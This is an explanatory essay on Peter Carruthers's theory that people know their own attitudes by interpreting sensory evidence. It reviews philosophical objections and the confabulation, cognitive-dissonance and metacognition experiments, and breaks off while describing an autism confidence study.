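# Peter Carruthers's The Opacity of Mind and the limits of introspective self-report

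## What the interpretive sensory-access theory says and why Carruthers holds it

Philosophers of mind use "self-knowledge" to mean a person's knowledge of their own mental states, such as being in pain, wanting coffee or having just decided to leave. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland who draws heavily on psychology and neuroscience, argues that people know their own judgments, decisions and beliefs in much the same way as they know other people's, by interpreting evidence that reaches them through the senses. He calls this the interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory. On this theory, people have some sensory evidence about themselves that nobody else has, above all their inner speech, or silent talking to oneself, but they still have to interpret it and can get it wrong.

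Carruthers is concerned with self-knowledge that seems trivially easy to get, mainly knowledge of current thoughts such as judging, actively wanting and deciding. In the preface to The Opacity of Mind, he sets aside knowledge of one's character, one's limits and what would make one happy, which everybody agrees is hard to come by. He gives less attention to stored beliefs and intentions, which people keep even while asleep, because almost everyone thinks that we know of them through the current thoughts that go with them. Philosophers class these thoughts, beliefs and intentions as propositional attitudes (attitudes for short), which are mental states whose content can be stated in a that-clause. Believing that whales are mammals is an attitude in this sense, though it doesn't involve the evaluation that psychologists mean by the word.

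### The view that Carruthers attacks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes René Descartes's argument that if a supremely powerful evil genius controlled your thoughts and wanted to deceive you, you could be wrong about nearly everything but still be certain that you are thinking. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, a 2011 essay for an online forum, Carruthers also attributes to Descartes the beliefs that nobody can be mistaken about their current thoughts and that having a thought puts you in a position to know that you have it. He finds similar beliefs in Aristotle, Augustine and Locke.

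Hardly anyone goes so far now. Most philosophers accept that people sometimes get their own thoughts wrong and that many thoughts are unconscious. But they still hold that, for at least some judgments, decisions and desires, a person has privileged access (a way of knowing that nobody else can use) and authority (other people cannot normally overrule what the person reports). Privileged access need not be accurate, since a method only one person can use could still be unreliable. Authority is the stronger claim, and Carruthers insists on a strong reading of it. When the philosopher Jordi Fernández suggested in the same forum that authority might only mean being more reliable about oneself than about others, Carruthers asked whether anyone would call a person authoritative who was right about themselves 25 per cent of the time and about others 20 per cent. He regards it as an open empirical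 question whether people have that sort of advantage.

Carruthers argues that psychological evidence can count against the traditional view of self-knowledge. Some philosophers disagree, because their claims are about the person and psychologists study the underlying processes. Philosophers of perception use this defense when they say that we see the world directly, whatever processing goes on in the brain. Carruthers replies that the defense fails for self-knowledge because the traditional view makes a comparison. It says that we know our own thoughts in a very different way from other people's, so evidence that the two ways are alike counts against it, at whatever level that evidence is described.

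Gilbert Ryle anticipated Carruthers in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he wrote that John Doe finds out about John Doe by the methods he would use on Richard Roe. Alex Byrne, who reviewed Carruthers's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Ryle counted "silent soliloquy" as evidence, along with behaviour. Many readers took Ryle for a crude behaviourist, which would make his view absurd, because nobody has to watch their own behaviour to learn that they are thinking about the weather. Carruthers also counts silent soliloquy as evidence, and he agrees with Ryle that having more evidence about oneself does not always lead to better conclusions.

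### The claims and the exceptions

Psychologists use the term "mindreading faculty" for the mental system that attributes thoughts and feelings to people. Carruthers's central claim is that people use this same faculty on themselves and have no separate one for introspection. Tim Fuller objected in the forum that the inputs are too different for a single faculty, since people can feel the position of their own limbs and the state of their own stomachs but not anyone else's. Carruthers replied by comparing mindreading to the sense of number. Humans and many animals can estimate how many items they see, how many sounds they hear or how many times they have tapped a finger, and nobody infers from this that they have three number faculties. He thinks a system counts as one faculty because its outputs share a subject matter and the same brain network produces them.

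The faculty's evidence is always sensory: sights, sounds, bodily feelings, visual imagery and inner speech, which Carruthers treats as something a person hears. Its output is an interpretation. Byrne takes the clearest definition of that word from an earlier Carruthers article, *How we know our own minds* (2009), which counts a process as interpretive if it draws on information about a person's circumstances, behaviour or other mental states. We must rely on the same kind of information to understand other people, and we apply the same principles, for instance that seeing leads to knowing or that choice reflects preference. Interpretation need not feel deliberate. On the telephone, we simply hear a friend as hoping, doubting or fearing something, although this involves a good deal of unconscious inference.

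In a dissertation defending the theory, *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, Rimkevičius (2019) also lists the claim that the faculty evolved for understanding others. The theory's other claims could be true even if this one were false.

Carruthers allows large exceptions. He thinks that people have non-interpretive access to what they see, hear and imagine. The mindreading faculty needs visual information to make sense of a smile or a gesture, and if it receives a representation of a smiling person, it can produce the judgment "I am seeing a person smiling" without further evidence. He extends this to some feelings, such as a present feeling of wanting or liking something. Rimkevičius gives the example of someone who wants to take home one picture and not another. They can report the want reliably, but they have to interpret to say what they like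 about the picture or whether they will still like it next week. Carruthers also exempts judgments that are part of a perception, such as seeing that there is a cat on the mat.

Byrne finds the title *The Opacity of Mind* misleading because, on Carruthers's theory, a large part of the mind is not opaque at all. The title also suggests that people know their own minds poorly, which the theory does not require. A person could depend on interpretation and still be right about themselves far more often than about anyone else. Byrne's point is fair. Carruthers's thesis is about how people know their attitudes, which is a separate question from how often they are right about them.

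### Why thoughts do not reach the mindreading faculty directly

Carruthers argues from how the mind is built that the mindreading faculty receives only sensory evidence. He adopts global workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene developed. In this theory, when someone attends to a sight or a sound, the brain broadcasts the information globally, making it available to many systems at once, including those that form memories, produce emotional reactions, draw inferences and make decisions. The mindreading faculty must also receive these broadcasts, because people could not read faces without them.

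A judgment that whales are mammals, on the other hand, has no look or sound. Carruthers calls such states amodal because they belong to no sense. If only sensory contents are broadcast, judgments and decisions never are, and the mindreading faculty can receive at most their sensory effects, such as a sentence in inner speech or a mental picture. Concepts can be broadcast along with sensory contents, which is how one sees a cat as a cat and not as a patch of fur-coloured shapes, but the decision to feed the cat is not broadcast.

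Carruthers argued more fully for this restriction in a later book, *The Centered Mind* (2015). There he argues that attention works by boosting activity in mid-level sensory areas of the brain, and that a mental state gets broadcast only through attention. Working memory, the workspace where people hold and manipulate information while they reason, depends on attention in the same way. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found much of this persuasive but thought the conclusion went further than the argument supports. Even if a thought needs sensory activity to enter the workspace, it does not follow that the thought itself is sensory. The reviewer adds that the studies behind the claim about attention all concern attention to sights and sounds. If an amodal judgment could enter the workspace with help from imagery, the mindreading faculty might have access to it there, and the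 argument from architecture would lose its force.

That argument is only part of Carruthers's case, which he describes as an inference to the best explanation. He asks which theory best accounts for all the evidence and fits best with the rest of cognitive science, and his preface says the answer remains "hostage to future discoveries". His main competitors are dual-method theorists, who say that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have non-interpretive access to their attitudes. They can accommodate the experiments in which people sincerely misreport their own attitudes. But Carruthers objects that they have no principled account of when people use each method, and that one mechanism is simpler than two.

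### Clowns on Jupiter

Fernández raised an apparent problem for ISA. He knows that he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, yet he has never done anything that could count as evidence of this belief, so there seems to be nothing for him to interpret.

Carruthers answers by describing what happens when someone is asked, "Do you believe there are clowns on Jupiter?" The person searches their memory for whether there are clowns on Jupiter, rather than searching their mind for a belief. They have probably never stored an answer, but they can immediately work one out from things they have stored. That information goes to the systems that produce speech, and the person says, aloud or inwardly, "There are no clowns on Jupiter", or, given how the question was put, "I believe there aren't any." They hear the sentence, and their language and mindreading faculties together interpret it as expressing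 a belief, just as they would a friend's remark. The person knows that they have the belief only after this interpretation.

Carruthers therefore holds that the report comes before the self-knowledge. Another participant, Dominic Murphy, thought that a person asked about life on Jupiter might simply remember what they think, without any mindreading. Carruthers replied that a report is an action, and a person needs only the belief to produce it. If knowledge of the belief came first, we would have to explain how the person acquired that knowledge. A correct report therefore does not prove that the speaker knew their own mind before speaking. If something other than memory shapes what people say, they can also report a belief they do not hold and then believe their own report.

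Byrne thinks that the sentence is dispensable. On his account, someone who wonders whether they believe that whales are mammals thinks about whales, concludes that whales are mammals, and infers "I believe that whales are mammals." The general pattern is to infer "I believe that p" from "p". The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the best-known illustration, in which a person asked whether they think there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, not their own mind. The inference reliably gives the right answer, because a person who reasons from a premise they accept already believes it. It still looks mad as reasoning, since facts about whales are no evidence of what anybody believes. The inference works even when the premise is false, so someone who wrongly thinks Carruthers was born in Uganda can correctly infer that she believes he was.

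Carruthers accepts this kind of step for perception, from "red tomato there" to "I am seeing a red tomato", but rejects it for belief. He argues that the question "Are whales mammals?" produces either a sentence or an image, or else a bare judgment. If it produces a sentence, the person is expressing a belief, and Byrne's account collapses into expressivism, the view that self-knowledge comes from expressing one's attitudes. If it produces a bare judgment, whatever part of the mind applies Byrne's rule would need the information that this judgment is now occurring. Supplying that information would require an inner sense, a faculty for detecting one's own thoughts, which Byrne meant to do without.

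Byrne accepts the bare judgment (with some doubts about the word "judgment") but denies that anything has to detect it. A person who hears the kettle whistling infers from this that the water is boiling, and doesn't need to know that they believe the kettle is whistling. Byrne sees no reason why that should change when the conclusion is about what they believe.

This seems right as a point about inference, and it moves the dispute back to the mind's architecture. Carruthers could say that an unspoken belief never reaches the mindreading faculty, where people apply the concept of belief. But Friedman and Petrashek raised a difficulty for this view in a commentary on his 2009 article. To work out that Louise, an expert on British history, knows that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, you have to use your own belief about the date. So the mindreading faculty seems able to draw on *what*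 you believe, which is all that Byrne's rule requires.

Two years after the book, Carruthers restated his theory in *On knowing your own beliefs* (Carruthers, 2013) and argued against a different sort of rival, theories on which knowing that one believes something is part of believing it. Byrne has kept to his position and defends it against other critics in *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson* (Byrne, 2026). His objection is the hardest one that ISA faces about belief, as opposed to decisions and momentary judgments.

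Fernández questions how people can use their inner speech as evidence of what they believe. Suppose a student says in inner speech that university fees should not go up. To conclude that she believes it, she seems to need some reason to think that her inner speech generally matches her beliefs. She could have checked the match only if she already had another way of knowing what she believes, in which case she does not know her beliefs by interpretation alone. Carruthers answers that nobody runs such a check on other people either. We hear what they say, notice no sign of deceit, and form a belief about what they think. That belief is knowledge if the process is generally reliable, and the same standard applies to oneself. This answer works for anyone who accepts that reliability is enough for knowledge. Those who also want the student to have grounds for trusting her inner speech will not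 be satisfied, though they will have the same trouble explaining how she knows what her friends think.

The other half of Fernández's worry concerns suspended judgment. He knows that he does not believe that the number of stars is even, and that he does not believe that it is odd. Someone who has suspended judgment presumably affirms neither in inner speech, so they have no sentence to hear. Carruthers does not discuss this case in his forum reply. He could perhaps treat it like the clowns, where the person searches memory, finds nothing, says "No idea", and interprets those words. Elsewhere in the forum he allows that feelings of low confidence can guide what people do before they have any thought about their own thinking, and such a feeling might prompt the words. But this is only a sketch of an answer, and it relies heavily on the failed search.

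### Why the mind seems open to itself

If all this interpreting goes on, it is odd that nobody notices. Carruthers's explanation is that the mindreading faculty works with two rules of inference:

- If someone thinks that they are in a certain mental state, then they are in it.
- If someone thinks that they are not in a certain mental state, then they are not in it.

The rules are false, but they save effort. When a stranger says "I want to help you", the listener already has to decide whether the stranger is sincere and whether the remark is ironic. In *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, Carruthers told the psychologist Steve Ayan that it would be hopeless to also have to work out whether the stranger has interpreted his own mind correctly. It is better to assume that the stranger knows his own mind, as he generally does.

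Applied to oneself, the same rules allow for neither error nor ignorance, so the idea of being wrong about one's own thoughts seems baffling. The rules also make interpretation stop sooner. A doubtful first reading of another person's remark can make the listener stop and think, but the first reading of one's own inner speech stands. That reading is usually correct, because the concepts that went into the sentence are still active when one hears it. A person who has been thinking about money, for example, will not take their own word "bank" to mean the side of a river.

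Murphy, who otherwise sides with Carruthers, doubted that there is any universal intuition to explain, since people often ask each other, "Is that really what you want?" He suspected, as Ryle had, that philosophers invented first-person authority, which would leave the two rules with nothing to explain. Carruthers replied that the question means "Or are you just saying that?" and challenges a person's sincerity, not their self-knowledge. He had also looked through the major figures of Western philosophy and consulted experts on the thought of ancient China and the Indian subcontinent. He found broadly Cartesian views everywhere, and no sceptics about knowledge of one's own mind, even where scepticism about the physical world flourished.

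This is suggestive, and Carruthers calls the claim of universality tentative. But a survey of philosophers is not the best test of whether philosophers invented an idea. Byrne adds that the two rules might explain why people find it hard to imagine being wrong about their own minds, but that whether access to one's thoughts involves interpretation is a technical question on which ordinary people have no intuition.

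### Conscious thought and conscious agency

Carruthers concludes that there are hardly any conscious attitudes and no conscious agency, claims that reach well beyond self-knowledge. As he explained to Ayan, some theorists count a mental state as conscious if the brain broadcasts it globally, and others if the person is aware of it without having to interpret themselves. He argues that judgments and decisions meet neither criterion. Inner speech and imagery meet both, so there are conscious thoughts in the everyday sense of sentences running through one's head, but the judging and deciding happen elsewhere.

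In an example from the review of *The Centered Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a traveller in Berlin is choosing between two routes to the airport. Her goal is to go by public transport. On Carruthers's account, that goal directs her attention and may prompt the inner sentence "I'd like to take public transportation", but it never becomes conscious itself. Nor, on his account, does her decision. When she says to herself that she will take the slower route with fewer changes, the sentence is her evidence that she has decided, not the decision itself.

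The reviewer was not convinced that the common-sense view is so badly mistaken. By a conscious goal, people may just mean a goal that has some conscious representative, such as the inner sentence, and Carruthers accepts that such goals exist. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, also argues that Carruthers has not shown that humans never consciously decide.

ISA's most serious implications are for free will. Rimkevičius notes that if ISA is true and a free act requires a conscious decision, nobody acts freely. Carruthers wrote in 2011 that the consequences for moral responsibility needed urgent attention. By the time he spoke to Ayan, he thought ISA was compatible with free will and responsibility, because conscious reflection still affects what people do, and because being free means acting in accordance with one's own reasons, conscious or not.

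## Experiments in which people misreport their own attitudes

If people interpret themselves as they interpret others, the same false clues should mislead them in both cases. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, lists this among six predictions that separate Carruthers's theory (ISA) from its rivals. Someone who sees a woman nodding along to a speech will think that she agrees with it. ISA implies that she may think so too, even if she is nodding for an unrelated reason. Carruthers regards experiments that use such false clues as perhaps the most directly relevant evidence for his theory. In these experiments people confabulate, which means that they sincerely but falsely report something about their own minds without realising that they are guessing.

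The experiments differ in what people get wrong. Someone can know that she prefers one coat to another but be wrong about what caused that preference. Few philosophers think we have privileged access to the causes of our preferences, so mistakes about causes are only weak evidence against the traditional view. To support ISA, experiments need to show people being wrong about the preference, judgment or decision itself.

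### Stockings, split brains and swapped photographs

The best-known experiment on how people misreport what causes their choices comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of people chose the pair furthest to the right and only 12 per cent the one furthest to the left. When asked for their reasons, people mentioned things like the knit, and almost all denied that position could have affected them.

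The shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did, but they may have been right that they judged the right-hand pair to be better made. Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that psychologists often conflate the considerations people act on with why those considerations move them, and that people frequently report the first correctly while having little idea of the second. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, proposes that people confabulate because they want to meet an obligation to explain their attitudes with reasons. Rimkevičius replies that ISA can allow for such a desire, but that the desire cannot fully explain confabulation, because people also misreport causes that nobody would offer as a reason.

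The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech. When Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, the man got up. Asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. He misreported an attitude, because the intention he cited did not get him out of his chair, though he may have formed it as he spoke. But few people have brains like his. Georges Rey, a philosopher at Maryland who defends a modest form of introspection, grants that split-brain patients may have only outward evidence to go on.

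Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people with intact brains in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face. People noticed only 13 per cent of the switches straight away, and no more than 26 per cent on the most generous count. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

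Choice blindness comes closer to supporting ISA, since people confirm one decision when they have made another. But participants may have forgotten their choice, since some had seen the faces for only two seconds, or they may have come to like the face in their hand. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for the results of a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg. They gave 160 people a survey about moral principles and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When participants read their answers aloud, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked. This looks like an error about a moral opinion, though perhaps not a very settled one.

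Carruthers's own evidence about decisions was weaker. Rimkevičius concedes that the two studies Carruthers relied on most may have too many methodological problems to support his conclusions, but points to better ones. In one, Jay Olson and colleagues used a sham brain scanner and told people it would influence which number they thought of. People chose the number freely but felt less in control of the choice. An observer who believed the scanner worked would also have underestimated their control.

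Carruthers also says that people who confabulate feel as if they are introspecting. Fiala and Nichols doubt this in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection* (2009). They point out that nobody has asked the participants, and that typical confabulations sound hesitant. One of Nisbett and Wilson's examples begins with "Gee, I don't really know". Gazzaniga showed a saw to the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient called Joe and a hammer to the left hemisphere. Joe drew a saw with his left hand but said he had seen a hammer. When asked why he had drawn a saw, he said he didn't know. If confabulated reports are less confident than ordinary ones, a different mechanism may produce them.

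Fiala and Nichols call their evidence anecdotal, and choice blindness experiments count against their view. Independent raters in the 2005 study found that people sounded equally certain whether or not the experimenter had switched the photograph. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared the wording of reports about switched and unswitched photographs and found very few differences. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, adds that confabulating about a switched choice involves the brain network that people use to understand others. Both Carruthers and a dual-method theorist would expect this, since the dual-method theorist already accepts that confabulators interpret themselves. The theories disagree about what happens when people report their attitudes correctly.

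Carruthers also draws on research into self-perception, the idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. In a 1980 study by Gary Wells and Richard Petty, students who thought they were testing headphones either nodded or shook their heads while listening to an argument for raising tuition from $587 to $750. Afterwards, the nodders judged an average of $646 to be fair, the head-shakers $467, and students who had made neither movement $582. This doesn't show that anyone misreported their attitude, because nodding may have made the students actually agree more. Pablo Briñol and Petty later found that nodding made people agree less when the arguments were weak, apparently because it gave them more confidence in their own thoughts, including their objections.

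### Essays against one's own view

The same ambiguity affects the experiments that Carruthers chose to illustrate his case in 2011. They come from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. The experimenter asks students who oppose higher tuition fees to write an essay in favour of them. Some students sign a form saying that they are taking part freely, and the experimenter gives the others the impression that they have little choice. According to Carruthers, usually only the students who think they chose freely go on to report a more favourable attitude to higher fees, although both groups argue equally well. The shift is often large, even on matters the students consider important.

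Carruthers adds that essay writers feel bad until they express a view closer to what they wrote, and that people who argue for what they do believe will also change the view they report if the experimenter convinces them that their essay will have bad consequences. In *Trivialization*, Simon, Greenberg and Brehm (1995) found that students who could relieve the discomfort either by changing their reported attitude or by playing down the importance of the issue used whichever option they were given first. A student who is asked first about importance may say that tuition hardly matters, though she rated it as very important a few weeks before, and then report that she is as opposed to the increase as ever. In 2006 Patrick Gosling and colleagues identified denying responsibility as a third form of relief.

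Carruthers's explanation is that a student who has just argued for an increase she opposes feels uncomfortable because her mindreading faculty registers that she freely did something bad. When the questionnaire asks for her opinion, she rehearses possible answers, and each one brings a feeling with it, an idea Carruthers takes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's account of decision-making. "I don't really mind" feels better than "I'm strongly against it", because if the increase would do little harm, so did her essay. She gives that answer, hears herself give it, and takes it to express her belief, as she would if a friend had said it. She feels better, but she now has a false belief about what she believes, because she still opposes the increase.

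Fernández objected that nobody works out what other people think by consulting their own mood, so even if Carruthers is right about these students, they are not treating themselves as they treat others. Carruthers replied that the student's discomfort affects what she says, but she doesn't use it as evidence. On his account, she interprets herself afterwards, when she hears her own answer and has no reason to doubt it. Her answer is therefore what misleads her, and it would mislead any other listener too.

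Carruthers thinks the traditional view cannot explain why the participant feels better. A direct question about fees ought to bring her real opinion to mind. If she had direct access to it, she would know she was lying, which should make her feel worse.

### The 2024 replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the standard finding with 4,898 students recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The main analysis included 3,822 of them. The experiment was modelled on a 1983 study with ten students in each group, and the researchers submitted their design and analysis for review before they collected data. One group of students was reminded that they could refuse, then wrote in favour of an unpopular policy, usually higher fees. A second group was simply told to start writing in favour of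 it. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies that a university committee might look into. Everyone then rated the unpopular policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Attitude after the essay (1–9) | Change from earlier survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
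| Argued for the policy, little choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Students given a free choice about arguing for the policy felt freer than those who were not, but their attitudes were no different. The standardised difference between the two groups was −0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Earlier meta-analyses had put the effect at 0.5 to 0.8. Arguing for the policy had a small effect, as both groups ended up about half a point more favourable to it than the students who wrote on other topics.

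Critics replied that the students with little choice still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance as well. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this justifies some scepticism about their result. But they found nine earlier studies whose authors reported support for dissonance theory even though the low-choice group felt even freer. They also collected about a hundred studies of this kind and found a median of 13.5 people per group. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 per group.

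The replication is a serious problem for Carruthers's argument. He could rule out self-persuasion because both groups wrote equally good arguments but only one group's attitudes shifted. In the replication, both groups shifted by the same amount. Perhaps students who spend a few minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees simply come to find them a little less objectionable, in which case those who say so are not confabulating. Vaidis and colleagues say they cannot definitively rule out self-persuasion.

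Part of Carruthers's explanation has more support. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who didn't, as he would expect. But in the free-choice group, the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort produced the shift in attitude. The students rated their feelings after giving their opinion, so Carruthers might answer that those who had already found relief may have remembered less discomfort, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

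ISA itself could be true even if choice has no effect. In a 1967 study by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, readers inferred a writer's opinion from an essay even when they knew that someone else had picked the side, though less strongly than when the writer had chosen it. Students who interpret themselves in the same way might shift their reported attitudes whether or not they had much choice. But one would expect a smaller shift in those with little choice, and the replication found no such difference.

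The replication did not test the dissonance finding that is now most useful to Carruthers, that people reduce dissonance in the first way they are offered. This finding rests on little data. Sleegers and colleagues count 33 participants in three groups in the relevant study by Simon and colleagues, and between 51 and 64 participants in four groups in each of Gosling's three studies. *Self-Esteem, Trivialization, and Attitude Change* reports an experiment that varied the order of the questions, in which people with low self-esteem played down the issue and did not change their reported attitude.

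### Did the students change their minds?

Murphy suggested in 2011 that the students' opinions might really change. On his account, they begin by opposing higher fees, end up opposing them less, and report both opinions correctly, but are wrong only about what changed their minds. There may be no *rational* process that leads from discomfort to a new belief, but people often change their minds for irrational reasons, and reducing dissonance could be one of them.

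Carruthers answered that Murphy had no explanation of how this would work. People shift only when they feel bad about what they have done, and not before someone asks them, since they will use a different form of relief if it comes first. Murphy would have to say that asking a question of someone who feels bad in the right way erases one belief and creates another before they answer. Carruthers thought that "a good explanation beats a non-explanation every time," and his own was built from established parts.

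That reply was reasonable in 2011 but is much weaker now, because if students persuade themselves while writing, no strange mechanism is needed and they already hold the new opinion before anyone asks. The only evidence against this explanation comes from the small studies of order. Carruthers could also appeal to a 2004 paper by Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack, who found that dissonance changed the attitudes people reported but not their implicit attitudes, which psychologists measure indirectly, for example through reaction times. This would make sense if the students' real opinions had not changed. But implicit measures may detect associations rather than beliefs, and these experiments also had only about ten people per group.

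### Unnoticed tags and two methods

Rey accepts that people make mistakes about their attitudes but thinks they have extra evidence that they sometimes overlook. He suggests that the mind tags the outputs of some of its processes, much as a computer adds ".doc" or ".jpg" to a file name, and that these tags help people tell whether they are doubting, hoping for or resenting something. Someone distracted by their situation, or by how they would like to see themselves, may fail to notice the tags. People watching a fast sequence of playing cards can miss a black heart because they don't expect one, but this doesn't show that they cannot see. Rey thinks confabulation likewise shows only that introspection sometimes fails. To show that people lack introspection, experiments would have to find failures in all kinds of cases, even when people are paying attention.

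Carruthers replied that he needs to show only that people go wrong about themselves when they have clues that would mislead them about somebody else, and get it right in similar cases without such clues. He argued that ISA predicts this pattern, while Rey can only explain it afterwards by appealing to lapses of attention. Rey answered that the misleading clues could themselves be what distracts people, so his view explains the same pattern. Carruthers then compared the tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden that vanish whenever anyone looks.

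Rey's view would be easier to assess if it came with a test, and it does suggest one. If people have tags, drawing attention to an attitude should make them report it more accurately. In another study in the same paper, Simon and colleagues reminded students of their original attitude, and the students then played down the issue and did not change what they said they believed. This fits Rey's view, but ISA can explain it too, because a reminder gives people fresh evidence of what they think. A better test would get people to concentrate on their opinion without telling them anything about it. (Rey's main positive argument, from what people know of their thoughts while lying quietly in bed, does not depend on these experiments.)

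These experiments also strengthen Carruthers's complaint that dual-method theorists, such as Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman, have not explained when people introspect and when they interpret themselves. Many of the experiments ask people directly about ordinary opinions, so obscure thoughts and inattention don't fully explain when people rely on interpretation. Rey replies that we can believe in eyesight without a general theory of when people pay attention. That seems right as a defence of the possibility of introspection, but it gives no reason to believe that people have it.

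If the pattern of errors Carruthers describes is real, it is a good reason to prefer ISA. In *Confabulation and Introspection*, a summary of his paper in the journal Synthese, Andreotta (2020) reviews the work on choice blindness, priming and split-brain patients. He agrees that people sometimes attribute to themselves attitudes they do not have, but argues that their errors do not follow this pattern. The dissonance experiments seemed to show the pattern most clearly, because students wrote the same essay and the experimenters varied only the clue about whether they had chosen to write it. The effect of that clue disappeared in 2024. Choice blindness still fits the pattern, because an onlooker who missed the card trick would also name the wrong face. But someone with direct access to their preferences might also be fooled if they trusted the photograph in their hand over their memory of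 choosing another.

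## Comparisons of self-knowledge with knowledge of other people

If people use one faculty to understand both themselves and others, the two abilities should depend on the same parts of the brain. Children should acquire them at about the same age, and an illness that damages one should damage the other. Given the same cues, people should draw the same conclusions about themselves as about somebody else. None of this follows if the mind has two separate systems, as Nichols and Stich argue. Goldman thinks we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place, so on his view someone could lose the ability to understand others and still know their own mind.

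The brain-imaging evidence fits ISA but does little to favor it over rival theories. Carruthers cites several studies in which people used the same brain network to attribute mental states to themselves and to others, though he admits that the evidence is less extensive and less clean than one might like. Michael Lombardo and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that some areas respond more strongly during one kind of attribution than the other. As Rimkevičius reports, Carruthers replied that these differences vary from study to study, and that some experiments asked people to remember their own mental state but to infer someone else's. This reply is reasonable, but Goldman would also expect a good deal of overlap.

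The evidence from children is similar. A 2001 meta-analysis by Henry Wellman and colleagues found that children become able to talk about their own false beliefs and other people's at about the same age, around four. Nichols and Stich cited experiments in which younger children could say what they themselves knew before they could say what someone else knew. Carruthers replied that these children could remember what they had seen but had to work out what the other person had seen. If so, they had better evidence about themselves, which is consistent with ISA.

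### Judging how well one has learned something

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging whether one will remember something. In *Metacognition and mindreading*, Koriat and Ackerman (2010) compared such judgments with judgments about another learner. Forty students in Haifa studied pairs of Hebrew words for as long as they liked. After each pair, they estimated their chances of recalling the second word when shown the first. They also watched a video of another student doing the same task and estimated her chances. They could see how long she spent on each pair, which the researchers had set at five or ten seconds, but not the words themselves.

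Students who judged themselves first gave themselves a 75 per cent chance of recalling the pairs they had studied quickly and a 54 per cent chance for those they had studied slowly. The lower estimate was sensible, because people tend to spend longer on harder pairs, and the students did recall fewer of those. Students who judged the woman in the video first gave her 58 per cent for the short times and 54 per cent for the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But students who had already judged themselves applied the same rule to her, giving her 70 and 53 per cent. A later experiment found little sign of this carry-over when students had studied the words without predicting their own recall.

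The philosopher Joëlle Proust took the study as evidence that people monitor themselves in two ways. In one, they rely on feelings, such as a sense of how easily a task is going, and need not think about their own minds. In the other, they apply a theory about what makes the task hard. Proust said that people who only watch someone else use a mistaken theory, that longer study means better recall. The results don't show this. The 15 students who judged the woman first and said they had gone by her study time shared no rule for other people. Nine thought that longer study meant worse recall, which was the rule they used for themselves, and six thought it meant better recall.

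ISA still has to explain why the students treated themselves differently. Carruthers agrees with Proust that feelings can guide learning without any thought about one's own mind. But he thinks a judgment such as "I will probably remember this" comes from the mindreading faculty, which has learned from the person's own experience that slow study goes with poor recall. It has had no chance to learn this about other people, so observers rely on whatever theory they hold. Proust objected that the students didn't know they were using study time. Nearly all of them said they had judged their own chances of recall by how closely the two words were related. Carruthers replied that people are generally unaware of what their mindreading faculty has learned.

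This reply is not very satisfying. If the mindreading faculty had learned the rule, it should have been able to apply it to a stranger, and these students had had years of studying in which to learn it. Koriat and Ackerman mention a possibility that helps ISA more. Learners may judge by the effort they feel rather than the time that has passed, and an observer cannot feel someone else's effort. The judgments would then differ because the evidence differs. Koriat and Ackerman conclude that different processes may be involved, but their experiment cannot settle this, since the observers never had the same evidence as the learners.

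### Autism and confidence

Many autistic people have difficulty working out what others think. Goldman, and Nichols and Stich, predicted that autistic people would know their own minds as well as anyone else. Carruthers predicted that they would have difficulty knowing their own minds too. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2021), which Carruthers co-authored, tested these predictions.

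The researchers compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each of 60 trials, participants decided which of two patches was the lighter blue, or which contained more pixels, and then answered the question "Are you confident?" They won points if they had chosen the right patch and lost points if they hadn't, with 30 points at stake if they said yes and 10 if they said no. The researchers also ran a gambling version with the same stakes, in which participants chose a triangle or a circle and nobody mentioned confidence.

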